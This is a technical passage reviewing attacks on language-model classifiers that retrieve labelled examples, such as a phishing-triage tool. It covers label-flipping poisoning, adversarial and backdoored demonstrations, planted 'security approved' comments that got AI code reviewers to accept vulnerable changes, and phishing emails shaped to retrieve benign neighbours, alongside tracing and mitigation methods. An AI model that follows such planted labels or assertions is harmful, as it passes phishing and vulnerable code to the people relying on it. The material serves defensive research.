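| What the attacker changed | Random examples | BM25 | SBERT | Instructor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the item (average of three attacks) | 59% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Wording of the examples | 24% | 28% | 31% | 31% |
| Labels of the examples | 89% | 91% | 91% | 89% |
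| Labels, keeping the class balance | 60% | 53% | 55% | 56% |
| Half the examples, replaced with irrelevant text | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% |

Swapping labels was by far the strongest attack. With examples retrieved by SBERT, Llama-2's accuracy on one set of film reviews fell from 95% to about 0.3%. It would have scored much higher by guessing or ignoring the examples, so it was following the false labels. Irrelevant text did little harm, which suggests an attacker gains little by filling the example store with it.

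Part of the attack's strength came from majority-label bias. When Yu and colleagues required the swaps to keep the number of examples in each class the same, the success rate dropped to between 53% and 60%. Retrieval made this version of the attack less effective. In their summary, they report that retrieval raised the success of attacks on examples by 2%, and in the body of the paper they give a range of 1% to 6%. Neither figure covers swaps with this restriction.

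The test also gave the attacker an unusual amount of control, because the attack used the model's probabilities to choose which labels to change for each item. Someone who plants entries weeks before sending an email can't do that, and may control only some of the five neighbours. Label swaps prepared on one model were also less effective against instruction-tuned models.

Swapped labels mislead people too. Students who saw 100 such prompts answered 63% correctly, compared with a baseline of 88%. So the correct answers to some of these items may no longer have been obvious once the examples contradicted them, and the model's errors don't all reflect blind copying.

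In the refund audit, some more recent models followed false labels closely, while others showed no such effect. False labels rarely turned Class-RAG's "unsafe" verdicts into "safe" ones, so an attacker would find it harder to get harmful prompts past that classifier than to get safe prompts labeled unsafe.

In security data, the closest test is the intrusion detection study by Apurba and colleagues, which planted relabelled attack records.

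### Small changes to an example's text

An attacker who can't set the labels can still alter the text of the examples. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced one such attack, advICL, in *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models*. It changes letters and words in the examples but leaves the labels and the item being classified unchanged. The attack succeeds when it turns a correct verdict into a wrong one.

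When LLaMA-7B sorted encyclopedia entries by topic, the attack succeeded 59% of the time with one example, 91% with four and 98% with eight. On film reviews, the success rate rose only from 42% to 56%. More examples usually help a model, but they also give the attacker more text to alter. The attacker in this test could change every example in the prompt, while most attackers could not change all five of the triage tool's neighbours.

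The attacker normally has to know the item in advance. A second version of the attack used examples designed to work on unseen items, and it reached 72% on the topic task. A phisher has little need for this version because they write the item themselves.

Yu and colleagues reran advICL with a tighter limit on how much text it could change. The attack succeeded 24% of the time with random examples and 28% to 31% of the time with retrieved ones. Examples altered to fool one model also failed to fool others. Both results suggest that the attack depends on tuning the text against the same model the victim uses, which is easier with an open model than with a commercial one that hides its probabilities.

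An attacker with full access to the model can do more. In *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning*, Zhou, Qiang and colleagues (2023) added a few words to each example so that the model would call every review positive. With eight altered examples, the share of negative film reviews that Llama 3.1 8B recognised fell from 81% to zero. With two, it fell only from 86% to 73%.

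Putting clean examples before the altered ones partly reversed the attack's effect. In one test on the older OPT-6.7B model, the attack cut the share of negative reviews recognised from 94% to 2%, and adding clean examples raised it to 56%. A retriever that reserves some places in the prompt for trusted entries might have a similar effect, but Zhou and colleagues chose their clean examples at random and didn't test retrieval.

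Two further attacks make the label check look even weaker. He, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*, chose text changes that disturb the model's internal representations, and reported large performance losses in experiments that included GPT-4. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, planted a backdoor, a hidden cue that triggers the attacker's chosen behaviour. All the poisoned examples had correct labels, yet the average success rate on OPT models was 95.0%, where success normally means that the model gives the attacker's label when the cue is present.

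For most example stores, altered text is probably a less urgent threat than false labels. It takes more preparation, and a single planted email that an analyst files as benign may change a verdict without any tuning. Altered text becomes more important once a team has secured its labels, because it would pass the label checks.

### Text that asserts a verdict

A stored example can also contain a false statement about its own safety, such as a code comment that a security review approved the function. The model may treat this statement as evidence. This differs from a prompt injection, which gives the model an instruction.

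The best evidence comes from code review. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) first tested six models on vulnerable and repaired code, with prompts that described the code as buggy, bug-free or neither. These descriptions generally swayed the models. Describing the code as bug-free had the strongest effect, causing the models to miss more vulnerabilities.

They then tested two review tools, Claude Code and CodeRabbit, on 33 changes that each reintroduced a known vulnerability. With neutral descriptions, the tools accepted four of the 33. Adding stock claims of authority or correctness did not help and sometimes aroused suspicion. But when the attackers could revise the accompanying text after each rejection, the tools accepted 32 of the 33 changes at least once. When the accepted changes were reviewed again, Claude Code accepted them 76% of the time and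 CodeRabbit 66%.

Those results show that attackers benefit from testing their text before they submit it. They revised it against a local copy of the review process, at little cost, and a real project would have received only the version that worked. A test with a fixed list of suspicious phrases would have made both tools look safe.

Removing the text was an effective defence. Deleting the description of the change restored detection in 16 of the 32 cases. Also deleting the commit message and code comments restored it in 12 of the remaining 16. The last four were the ones the tools had accepted even with neutral descriptions. A code classifier could remove the same kinds of text from its stored examples and from new items. Email is harder to clean because a false assurance in the body is part of the message the model has to judge.

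Other studies differ on how much such text matters. *Trusting the Tool* summarises one in which false safety claims in code comments, including invented tool reports, helped vulnerable code evade detection. In that study, separating the code from unverifiable comments was a better defence than telling the model to distrust them. *Trusting the Tool* also cites a benchmark of 100 samples in which hostile comments had no significant effect on frontier models. The two results may differ because of the models, the wording or the small sample. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of planted statements depends on both the system and the task, so a filter that resists them in content moderation may still be vulnerable in phishing detection.

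In all these tests, the statement was about the item under review. A statement in a retrieved example is about a different case, so it influences the verdict less directly. It could make a false benign label seem justified, or make a malicious example look harmless despite a correct label. The effect is probably weaker than in code review, but a team can measure it by classifying the same item with and without the statement in the retrieved example.

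### Shaping the item

The last route requires no access to the store. The similarity score compares the embedding of a stored example with the embedding of the item being classified, and the attacker writes that item. A phisher who rewrites the mailbox warning in the style of the company's IT notices moves its embedding towards theirs. In the earlier example, the best-matching phishing email scored 0.91. If five genuine notices scored above 0.91 against the rewritten warning and no phishing email did, all five retrieved examples would be benign and correctly labelled.

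Imitating the style of genuine mail is not hard. Banks and delivery firms send the same notices to millions of people, and an attacker with a single stolen mailbox could see how the IT department writes. The attacker only needs to know what kind of genuine mail is likely to be in the store, not which emails are there.

The attacker still has to keep whatever makes the item harmful. A phishing email needs its link, and a network attack has to send the traffic that does the damage. The model can examine that part directly, regardless of which examples are retrieved. So this method works best when the harmful part barely changes the embedding and the model can't easily recognise it, as with a link to an unfamiliar but plausible domain.

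The attacks on items that Yu and colleagues tested are only partly relevant, because they used typos or similar words to mislead the model and were not designed to control what the search returned. With the best retriever, the attack success rate was 4.87 points lower than with random examples, using the relative definition above. Yu and colleagues suggest that related examples give the model context that makes up for the altered words. An attacker who targets the search could remove this advantage by making it return related examples that support the wrong verdict.

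They also propose a defence called DARD that needs no retraining. It creates altered versions of the stored examples and adds those that the model misclassifies to the store, with their correct labels. The search can then match an altered item to an altered example of the correct class. It may return only one version of each example per prompt. Without this limit, most of the retrieved examples were variants of the same text, and both accuracy and robustness fell.

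Yu and colleagues tested DARD on one dataset, RTE, where the model decides whether one text supports another. The figures are success rates averaged over the same three attacks on items.

| Retriever | Without DARD | With DARD | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 74% | 63% | −11 points |
| SBERT | 88% | 59% | −30 points |
| Instructor | 82% | 72% | −11 points |

The headline 15% reduction compares BM25 without DARD to SBERT with it. Comparing each retriever with and without DARD gives a smaller gain for two of them and a much larger one for SBERT. Fine-tuning the model on altered examples reached 60%, about as good as DARD with SBERT, and gave higher accuracy on unaltered items (77% against 72%).

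For the triage tool, the equivalent would be to store rewritten versions of known phishing emails, labeled as phishing, including some in the style of genuine IT notices. A phishing warning disguised as an IT notice might then retrieve some of these along with the real notices. The extra entries could also cause false alarms, since genuine notices would retrieve them too. DARD's tests covered only altered items, so they don't show whether it would help when an attacker can write to the store.

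## Finding the examples behind a wrong verdict

Suppose the triage tool classified a mailbox warning as benign, and an employee typed a password into the linked page. The team wants to know which retrieved examples, if any, caused the mistake. The audit described earlier can't show this because it averages over many emails. Instead, the team has to rerun this email with altered prompts. They need a log of the original prompt to do this, because the example store may have changed.

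### Checks in order of cost

The number of calls depends on how many versions of the prompt each check requires. The counts below assume five examples and 20 runs per version.

| Check | Versions of the prompt | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the original prompt | 1 | 20 |
| Remove all the examples | 1 | 20 |
| Remove one example at a time | 5 | 100 |
| Flip one stored label at a time | 5 | 100 |
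| Remove two examples at a time | 10 | 200 |

If the model still answers "benign" in nearly every run without examples, the fault probably lies with the model or its instructions. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) proposes this check for question-answering systems. It attributes an error to the model if the model gives the same wrong answer without retrieval. The check correctly identified 97% of errors that had occurred without an attack, but that figure doesn't measure how often it attributes an error to the model when an attacker caused it.

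That mistake is more likely with a classifier because it has only two possible verdicts. In the log-odds illustration, the model classified the mailbox warning as benign 27% of the time without examples, so a single such run would make the poisoned examples look harmless about that often.

When the software removes an example, it should leave that place empty. If the search fills it with the sixth-best match, a change in the verdict could come from either the removal or the new example.

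### Two copies that hide each other

Suppose an attacker planted two near-copies of the mailbox warning, A and B, both labelled benign, and the other three examples are genuine. The model answers "phishing" in 1 of 20 runs with all five examples and in 15 of 20 with none, so the examples are clearly responsible for the wrong verdict. The last two columns give the number of "phishing" verdicts in 20 runs. These counts are invented.

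| Example | Similarity | Stored label | Example removed | Label flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (planted) | 0.97 | benign | 2 | 9 |
| B (planted) | 0.96 | benign | 1 | 8 |
| C | 0.91 | phishing | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0.89 | phishing | 0 | 1 |
| E | 0.86 | benign | 2 | 3 |

Removing any one example changes almost nothing, because either planted copy, A or B, is enough to produce the wrong verdict. Removing examples one at a time therefore doesn't reveal the copies' effect. When the team removes A and B together, the model answers "phishing" in 16 of 20 runs. Removing any of the other nine pairs produces that answer in between 0 and 3 runs.

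Flipping an example's label can reveal a hidden copy sooner than removing the example, because the flipped example pushes the verdict towards "phishing" instead of "benign". If removing an example changes the verdict but flipping its label doesn't, the model is probably reacting to the example's text rather than its label.

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, showed that removing one retrieved text at a time often fails to identify the texts behind a wrong answer. For each question, Llama 3.1 8B received 50 retrieved texts, typically including five poisoned ones that supported the same wrong answer. Each method selected five texts as the likely causes. Removing one text at a time and measuring the drop in the wrong answer's probability gave a precision of only 24% to 34% on three sets of questions, compared with about 10% for guessing.

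Showing the model each text alone did much better, with a precision of 74% to 87%. For the mailbox warning, this takes five versions of the prompt, as many as removing one example at a time, and it would identify both A and B. But it can miss examples that change the verdict only in combination.

Removing examples in pairs also fails if the attacker plants three copies. With five examples, a team can test all 32 subsets, but with 20 there are 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and over a million subsets in total. A practical shortcut is to group very similar examples and remove one whole group at a time.

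All these checks measure influence, and a correctly labelled near-copy can influence the verdict as much as a poisoned one. Once the team has found the influential examples, an analyst should therefore judge each one's text without seeing its stored label.

### Searching for texts that support the answer

Automated tracing methods can search beyond the five examples in the prompt. Most of them start from a reported error and look for the stored texts responsible. RAGForensics, from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, uses a language model as the judge:

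1. Retrieve the top-k texts for the question that received a wrong answer.
2. Show the judge the question, the wrong answer and one text at a time. Ask whether the text tries to induce that answer, regardless of whether the answer is true.
3. Set aside every text that gets a "yes" and search again without it.
4. Stop once the judge has cleared *k* texts.

Across three question sets and three attacks, the method wrongly flagged 0.4% to 2.7% of the honest texts and missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned ones. It did much worse in the tests for *Who Taught the Lie?*, which included attacks that make a system refuse to answer. On one question set, it missed 61% to 80% of the poisoned texts from these refusal attacks. In one case, the judge classified a planted refusal as a standard disclaimer.

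*Who Taught the Lie?* introduces an alternative called RAGOrigin, which ranks the stored texts by similarity to the question and gives them to the model in batches of *k*. It stops when only half of the batches so far have reproduced the wrong answer. For example, if the first batch reproduces it and the second doesn't, the search ends after two batches, which is ten texts when *k* is five.

RAGOrigin then gives each of these texts three scores. One is the text's embedding similarity to the question. The other two come from a small open model, which estimates how probable the question is given the text, and how probable the wrong answer is given the text and the question. RAGOrigin puts the scores on a common scale, averages them and splits the texts into two clusters. It flags the cluster with the higher average.

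Across five sets of questions and nine attacks, RAGOrigin flagged at most 3% of the honest texts and missed at most 1% of the poisoned ones. Zhang and colleagues report that it cost at most $0.0004 per error and took about two seconds, though that speed relied on a machine with eight high-end GPUs. The clustering step splits the texts into two groups even when none is poisoned, so before using it routinely, a team should first establish that retrieval caused the error.

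### Measuring influence inside the model

AttnTrace uses attention weights, which show how strongly a model draws on each earlier token (a word or part of a word) when it produces its answer. It appends the wrong answer to the prompt and runs both through an open model. For each retrieved text, it then averages the answer's attention weights on the five tokens that received the most attention. Averaging over all the tokens would dilute the signal, because most of a text's attention falls on a few of them.

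Near-copies cause the same problem here as in single removals, since the model divides its attention among them and each one looks less important. AttnTrace therefore repeats the measurement on 30 random subsets, each with 40% of the texts, and averages the results. With the triage tool's five examples, each subset would hold two. If a subset contains A, the chance that it also contains its near-copy B is 1 in 4, so most measurements of A would be made without B.

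Wang and colleagues compared the three methods on two kinds of attack. In one, five texts each supported the wrong answer. In the other, the attacker split an instruction across four texts, none of which was enough on its own.

| Method | Precision, five self-sufficient texts | Precision, one split instruction | Seconds per error, first attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics | 98% | 11% | 172 |
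| RAGOrigin | 97% | 33% | 4 |
| AttnTrace | 95% | 78% | 8 |

RAGForensics and RAGOrigin check each text separately, so they miss texts that cause a wrong answer only in combination. AttnTrace can trace answers from commercial models by using an open model as a stand-in. In one test with three poisoned texts per question, it used Llama 3.1 8B to trace GPT-5's answers and found 97% of the poisoned texts.

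*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, which runs before the model answers and doesn't need a reported error. For each retrieved text, TRACE computes how strongly each token affects the probability of the phrase "Yes, the answer is:". It keeps the five most influential tokens, excluding punctuation, very common words and words already in the question. It then joins adjacent tokens into phrases and flags any phrase that recurs in enough texts as a suspected target answer.

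In a second phase, TRACE measures which tokens most affect the probability of each suspected answer. It raises an alert if the same influential tokens again appear in several texts. With a balanced setting on three models, it detected 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean searches. A stricter setting reduced false alarms to about 8%.

If one search in 1,000 were poisoned, the balanced setting would raise about 149 false alarms for every attack detected. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend TRACE as a screen before further checks. They also exclude attacks that plant a single text, because nothing would recur.

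### When honest examples contain the answer

These methods were built mainly for question answering, where a passage that supports a false answer is suspicious in itself. In the triage tool's example store, about 1,400 of the 2,000 entries contain the word "benign", and most of them are correct, so an entry isn't suspicious just because it supports a wrong "benign" verdict.

RAGForensics would probably fail badly here. Its judge flags texts that encourage the answer "benign", and every example with that label arguably does. RAGForensics would discard these examples and keep searching until it had five labelled phishing. If the search were uninformative, it would discard about 12 benign entries on average (5 × 0.7 / 0.3). The rerun would then give the right verdict for the mailbox warning, so the repair would look successful even though most of the discarded entries were legitimate.

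A better prompt for the judge would hide the stored label and ask whether the email is phishing. An entry would be suspect if the judge's answer contradicted the stored label. The judge could still make the same mistake as the classifier when an email is hard to classify.

RAGOrigin has some encouraging evidence on one-word answers. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, its miss rate for poisoned texts was zero to two decimal places, and it flagged at most 3% of the honest ones. But passages that help answer a yes-or-no question aren't normally labeled "yes" or "no", whereas every stored email has a label. RAGOrigin also treats close similarity to the question as a warning sign. Genuine IT notices built from the same template as the mailbox warning would score highly on similarity, and their benign labels would also raise their scores for supporting the wrong answer.

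TRACE treats agreement as suspicious, which causes false alarms even in question answering. On 17 questions for which at least three honest passages supported the correct answer, its false-alarm rate across three models rose from 13% to 39%. Agreement is routine in the triage tool. If the search were uninformative, four or five of the examples would be benign 53% of the time. If the instruction listed the permitted verdicts and TRACE treated that instruction as part of the question, its filter would discard the word "benign". TRACE would then raise fewer false alarms but couldn't detect the attack through that word. Chen and colleagues caution that TRACE may perform differently on true-or-false questions.

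AttnTrace depends less on the answer's content, since it ranks texts by the attention they receive. This fits Gao and Gao's finding that some attention heads copy labels from matching examples. But a legitimate example that nearly matches the input could also rank first, and the method always returns a fixed number of suspects. For a classifier with five examples, removing examples and flipping their labels are probably better starting points, because these tests measure how the actual model's verdict changes.

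### Checking the store itself

A team can also look for bad labels before they cause an error. Dennis Wilson described an early rule for this in *Asymptotic Properties of Nearest Neighbor Rules Using Edited Data* (1972). The rule compares each stored case with its nearest neighbours, typically three, and deletes the case if most of them have a different label. New items are then compared only with the cases that remain.

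The rule would catch the two planted copies if each one's nearest neighbours were the other copy and two genuine phishing emails. With three planted copies it would fail, because each copy's neighbours would include the other two, whose benign labels would outvote the third neighbour's label. The rule could miss the tired analyst's three mislabelled emails for the same reason. Worse, it would delete a genuine phishing email whose three nearest neighbours were the planted copies. The defence tested on the intrusion detector, covered later, also compares labels with embeddings.

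Rare but correct cases are at risk even without an attacker. The first phishing email to imitate a new IT notice may have only genuine notices as neighbours, so the rule would delete the example the tool most needs. The imbalance of the store makes this worse. Where the embeddings can't separate the classes, the chance that at least two of three neighbours are benign is

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78%.

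If this were true of the whole store, one pass would delete about 470 of the 600 phishing emails and 302 of the 1,400 benign ones, reducing the share of phishing from 30% to 11%. Better embeddings would reduce the damage, but the most deceptive phishing emails would still be the most likely to be deleted.

Sarah Jane Delany and Pádraig Cunningham addressed part of this problem for spam filters in *An Analysis of Case-Base Editing in a Spam Filtering System* (2004). Their method looks for stored emails that cause others to be misclassified. It deletes such an email only if the emails it helps to classify correctly would still be classified correctly without it. The method therefore keeps an unusual email that causes no errors, but it can still delete a rare phishing email that causes a false alarm, because few other emails depend on it for correct classification.

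An analyst should therefore review an entry that disagrees with its neighbours, rather than have it deleted automatically. The analyst should also see when each entry arrived and who it came from, since a group of planted entries may look consistent in every other respect.

### Repairing the store

A person should confirm the diagnosis before the team deletes any examples, because attackers can abuse the reporting process too. Zhang and colleagues warn that false error reports could get honest texts removed. A phisher with a stolen account might report correct phishing verdicts as false alarms until the team deleted the examples behind them.

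Correcting a mislabelled email is often better than deleting it, since a real phishing email is a useful example once it has the right label. If entries were planted, the team should remove them, close the account or feed that supplied them, and review everything else it contributed. Keeping a copy of the planted entries outside the store preserves the evidence.

Removing an entry from the source record may not remove it from the search. The blog post *資料投毒與知識庫污染* ("Data Poisoning and Knowledge Base Contamination") (Eric, 2026) demonstrates this with a fictional refund policy, in which an unauthorised edit changed the refund period from 30 days to 180. After Eric withdrew the edited version from the source record, all five test queries still retrieved it because the search used an older copy of the data. After Eric rebuilt that copy, none did. The test used one document and a simple word-matching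 search, so it shows how the failure happens but not how common it is.

The triage team should therefore rebuild the index and clear any caches, replicas and backups that could restore the old entries. It should then search again with the mailbox warning and inspect the results. Removing A and B moves the entries ranked sixth and seventh into the top five, and either could be another planted copy.

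The last step is to rerun the classifier on the affected items, which requires a log of the entries retrieved for each verdict. Suppose the log lists A or B for 40 emails, and rerunning them with the repaired store changes 11 verdicts from benign to phishing. An analyst should check those 11 emails, and the team should warn the recipients.

If the tool saves its own verdicts, the team also has to correct the saved labels that the analyst confirms as wrong, find the later emails that retrieved those entries, and rerun those emails. The team can stop when a round produces no corrections.

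## Limiting how far retrieved examples can move the verdict

Besides tracing bad examples after someone reports a wrong verdict, a team can limit the influence of retrieved examples in advance. It can control what enters the store, which examples the search returns, how the prompt presents them and what the software does with the model's answer. Most of the evidence for these limits comes from refund decisions, question answering and short texts such as film reviews, so a team should repeat its audit after adding any of the limits.

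### Controlling the store

Every entry needs a provenance record showing who sent the email, how it reached the store, who labelled it and when. This lets a team find everything a stolen account contributed, and lets the search skip entries from an untrusted source. Restricting who can write to the store matters as much. For example, the triage tool might let only analysts set labels, and keep user reports and imported feeds in a holding area that the search ignores until an analyst confirms them.

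OWASP (2026) says its new list of risks is based on thousands of real incidents. SC Media reports that the list ranks supply chain risks fourth, data and model poisoning fifth, and vector and embedding weaknesses ninth. All three apply to an example store that imports a shared threat feed. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, from the previous edition, names insiders and unverified data providers among the sources of poisoned data. It recommends fine-grained access controls and strict partitions between groups of users. Partitions mainly stop people from reading data they shouldn't see, but they can also keep one group's entries from influencing another group's verdicts.

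These controls don't stop an attacker who sends harmless mailbox notices and waits for staff to file them, because an authorised analyst adds each entry with a correct label. The holding area also slows the response to new campaigns.

Reviewing every label is expensive, so analysts should start with the entries that the search returns most often, and relabel them without seeing the stored label. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the refund audit, DeepSeek decided 34 close calls using cases retrieved from a store of 468. Flipping a random half of the store's labels (234) moved approval 30.1 points towards the false labels. Flipping only the labels of the 47 or so entries that ranked highest in the searches moved it 53.3 points. Starting with the most-returned entries would still miss an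 entry planted for one future email, since the search may never have returned it before that email arrives.

### Balancing the classes

Class-balanced selection searches each class separately and takes the same number of examples from each. For the triage tool, that could mean the three nearest phishing emails and the three nearest benign ones. An attacker who plants three benign copies would fill the benign places but could not push out any phishing examples.

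In *Leveraging positional bias of LLM in-context learning*, Szczęsny, Markiewicz and colleagues tested class-balanced sets of examples on three open models, drawing the examples at random within each class. In one set of tweets, the rarest class made up 9% of the data. Balancing raised that class's F1 from 0.568 to 0.618 for an 8B Llama model and from 0.439 to 0.497 for Mixtral, but only from 0.619 to 0.628 for a 70B Llama model.

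Balancing the labels also discards useful evidence. If the five nearest neighbours of a new email are all correctly labelled phishing, their agreement is a sign that the email is phishing too, but a balanced search replaces some of them with less similar benign emails. An even split may also suggest to the model that half of all email is phishing, which could increase false alarms. The planted copies also remain in the prompt, so the copying effect can still influence the verdict.

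Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *CLL-RetICL*, try to choose better examples within each class by also comparing each example with the label words. For an item *q* and a stored text *s* with label *y*, the score is

score(*s*) = sim(*q*, *s*) + *w* × ln [exp(sim(*s*, *y*)) / average of exp(sim(*s*, *y*′)) over the other labels *y*′].

The weight *w* is 1 by default. With two labels, the formula reduces to

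score(*s*) = sim(*q*, *s*) + *w* × [sim(*s*, *y*) − sim(*s*, *y*′)].

An example therefore ranks higher if its embedding is closer to the word for its own label than to the word for the other label. Lin and colleagues used the three highest-ranked examples from each class. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 90B Llama 3.2 model and Mistral Large.

| Examples | Film reviews | Grammaticality | Emotions | News topics |
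|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.73 | 68.10 | 57.48 | 91.20 |
| Nearest neighbours | 94.24 | 72.38 | 67.23 | 92.89 |
| Nearest in each class | 93.27 | 80.83 | 67.53 | 90.63 |
| Label-aware score, in each class | 95.28 | 82.26 | 72.88 | 91.47 |

Balancing alone greatly improved accuracy on grammaticality but lowered it on film reviews and news. The label-aware score improved on balancing in all four tasks, by 0.8 to 5.4 points, though plain nearest neighbours still did best on news. The gain on grammaticality is uncertain because the paper lists the Llama model's accuracy with balanced examples as 74.52% in one table and 64.52% in another.

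Lin and colleagues say that their method prevents the copying effect, but they did not flip any labels to check. The formula contains no penalty for closeness to the item. What it can do is demote a mislabelled copy. Suppose a planted copy of the mailbox warning has a similarity of 0.97 to the new email, 0.10 to "benign" and 0.25 to "phishing". Its score is 0.97 + 0.10 − 0.25 = 0.82. A genuine notice with similarities of 0.86, 0.20 and 0.15 scores 0.91 and overtakes it. (These numbers are invented.)

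The same rule would demote a correctly labelled phishing email that reads like a genuine notice, which is the kind of example the tool most needs. The method also depends on meaningful label words. When Lin and colleagues used abbreviations such as "ENTY" for question types, the method scored one point lower than plain balancing.

### Capping near-copies and shuffling the order

A limit on near-duplicates keeps only the best match from each group of very similar entries. In the earlier attack, three planted copies produced a 3–2 majority for benign. If the search keeps one copy and replaces the other two with the next-best entries, the labels become benign, phishing, phishing, benign, phishing, which restores the phishing majority. A limit of one example per sender or feed works the same way and relies on the provenance record.

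Merging near-copies also reduces the evidence from genuine campaigns, since three correctly labelled copies of last month's phishing email become one. An attacker can get around this by rewording the copies until they fall below the similarity threshold, or by sending them from several accounts. Even when the copies are merged, the one that remains can still steer the verdict. Removing near-copies altogether weakened the label effect in the refund audit, but for phishing it would discard the best evidence about a known campaign. A milder option is to demote suspicious examples instead of removing them, as the intrusion detection defence in the next section does.

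Shuffling the examples for each email stops an attacker from relying on the last place in the prompt, where recency bias is strongest. Shuffling once adds no model calls, but combining verdicts from several orders takes one extra call for each order after the first. Szczęsny and colleagues found that the best and worst orderings of balanced sets differed by only one to three points on average, and that random order came within 1.5 points of the best.

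*Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the order of retrieved documents affects whether a model answers correctly. Each question scores 1 − 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of correctness (1 or 0) across different orders of the same documents. A question answered correctly in two of three orders scores 0.06, and one answered the same way in every order scores 1, even if the answer is always wrong. All 11 models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged more than 0.75. The documents were mostly unlabelled passages, so reordering labelled examples might change verdicts more.

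Repeating the same prompt without shuffling did little to reduce the influence of false labels in a test by Yao and colleagues. When a quarter of the stored labels were wrong at random, they measured a shift of 18.3 points towards the false labels. Taking the majority of four verdicts reduced the shift only to 17.6 points. Repetition averages out the model's randomness, but every run contains the same false labels.

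### Hiding, questioning or replacing the labels

The software can leave the stored labels out of the prompt, tell the model to question them, or replace them with new ones. Yao and colleagues compared all three. To replace labels, they had a verifier model decide each retrieved case from its facts and the written policy, without seeing the stored label. The prompt then showed the verifier's decision instead.

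They also tried a cheaper, selective version. One call screened all three retrieved cases, and only those with low confidence or a very close match to the request got their own call. The verifier was either DeepSeek or Claude Haiku 5.5, and DeepSeek always made the final decision.

The table shows how far approval moved towards the false labels, compared with the same store with correct labels. "Aimed" means the false labels were on the entries that ranked highest in the searches.

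| What the prompt contained | 25% wrong, random | 10% wrong, aimed | 25% wrong, aimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored labels | +18.3 | +53.3 | +40.2 |
| Stored labels and an instruction to re-derive each decision | +10.8 | +43.1 | +39.2 |
| No labels | +2.9 | +17.6 | +16.7 |
| Labels re-decided by DeepSeek | −2.0 | +7.8 | +4.9 |
| Labels re-decided by Haiku | +3.9 | +8.8 | +9.8 |
| Selective re-decision by DeepSeek | +5.9 | +10.8 | +8.8 |
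| Selective re-decision by Haiku | −1.0 | +8.8 | +9.8 |
| No examples | +7.8 | +21.6 | +18.6 |

The model in the last row sees no examples, so false labels can't influence it. Its verdicts still differ from those made with a clean store because it also lacks the correct labels, which push the verdict in one direction. Hiding the labels gives a similar result for the same reason. When the false labels were aimed, all four forms of re-decision did better than hiding the labels or leaving out the examples, probably because most of the new labels were correct and restored that influence. Against random errors, two of the four did worse than hiding the labels.

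The instruction helped somewhat against random errors, but hardly at all when a quarter of the labels contained targeted errors. Like the warnings in the refund audit, it takes little effort to add but can't serve as the main defence. Hiding labels protects more reliably against false ones, but the facts of unlabelled cases can still shift a verdict.

The evidence for re-decision is weaker than it looks in the table. The table's figures come from an additional analysis and have no intervals. In the test Yao and colleagues had planned, re-decision had to remove at least 70% of the shift caused by random errors. It removed 31% to 50%, and the intervals included zero. This result was worse than the table's partly because the planned measure also counted the verifier's own mistakes. DeepSeek had also confirmed many of the store's reference labels, which favours DeepSeek as a verifier.

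Re-decision can do harm even when every label in the store is correct. On such a store, it changed 21.6% to 30.4% of DeepSeek's decisions, compared with 14.7% when the researchers repeated the original prompt. Only one of the four verifiers changed clearly more decisions than repeating the prompt did.

For the triage tool, full re-decision adds five calls per email. The team could instead re-decide all 2,000 entries once, save the results, and repeat this whenever the model changes. But a stored label may reflect facts that aren't in the email's text. An analyst may have opened the link in a safe environment or phoned the supposed sender, and a verifier that reads only the email would lack that information. The deception that misleads the classifier may also mislead the verifier. When the new label contradicts the stored one, an analyst should decide which is right.

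Changing the label words is a weaker measure. Lyu and colleagues proposed replacing labels with synonyms so that the model can't just copy its answer from the examples. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, Lyu's method was 1.0 to 11.0 points less accurate than plain nearest neighbours on all four tasks. It also selects examples differently, so the synonyms may not explain the whole gap. On film reviews, changing "positive" and "negative" to "great" and "terrible" raised the Llama model's accuracy with balanced examples from 90.82% to 92.48%, but lowered it with the label-aware score from 95.06% to 93.90%. A team can easily try several pairs of words, but it should choose between them by testing on its own emails.

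### Calibrating the output

Calibration estimates how far the prompt pushes the model towards each label and then corrects for the push. Zhao and colleagues replace the item with a text that has no content, such as "N/A", and record the model's probabilities for it, **p**_cf. For a real item with probabilities **p**, the corrected probabilities are

**p**′ = softmax(**W** **p** + **b**), with **W** = diag(**p**_cf)⁻¹ and **b** = 0.

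In other words, the method divides each label's probability by the probability that the same label received for the empty text. The label with the largest result wins. (The softmax only rescales the results so that they add up to 1.)

With one prompt, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being a positive review. Suppose a real review gets 58% positive and 42% negative. Dividing each by the corresponding probability for "N/A" gives 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94 for positive and 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10 for negative, so the verdict changes to negative. With two labels, this correction raises the cut-off for a positive verdict from 50% to 61.8%.

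Fei and colleagues found that "N/A" itself leans towards "positive" in sentiment tasks, and that it misses the bias that comes from a field's vocabulary. Their version, domain-context calibration, uses *M* = 20 random texts made from words in the items being classified. Each text is as long as an average item. In the notation used earlier for the context *C* and the item *x*,

P̄(*y* | *C*) = (1/*M*) Σⱼ *p*(*y* | random textⱼ, *C*),

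and the verdict is the label *y* with the largest *p*(*y* | *C*, *x*) / P̄(*y* | *C*).

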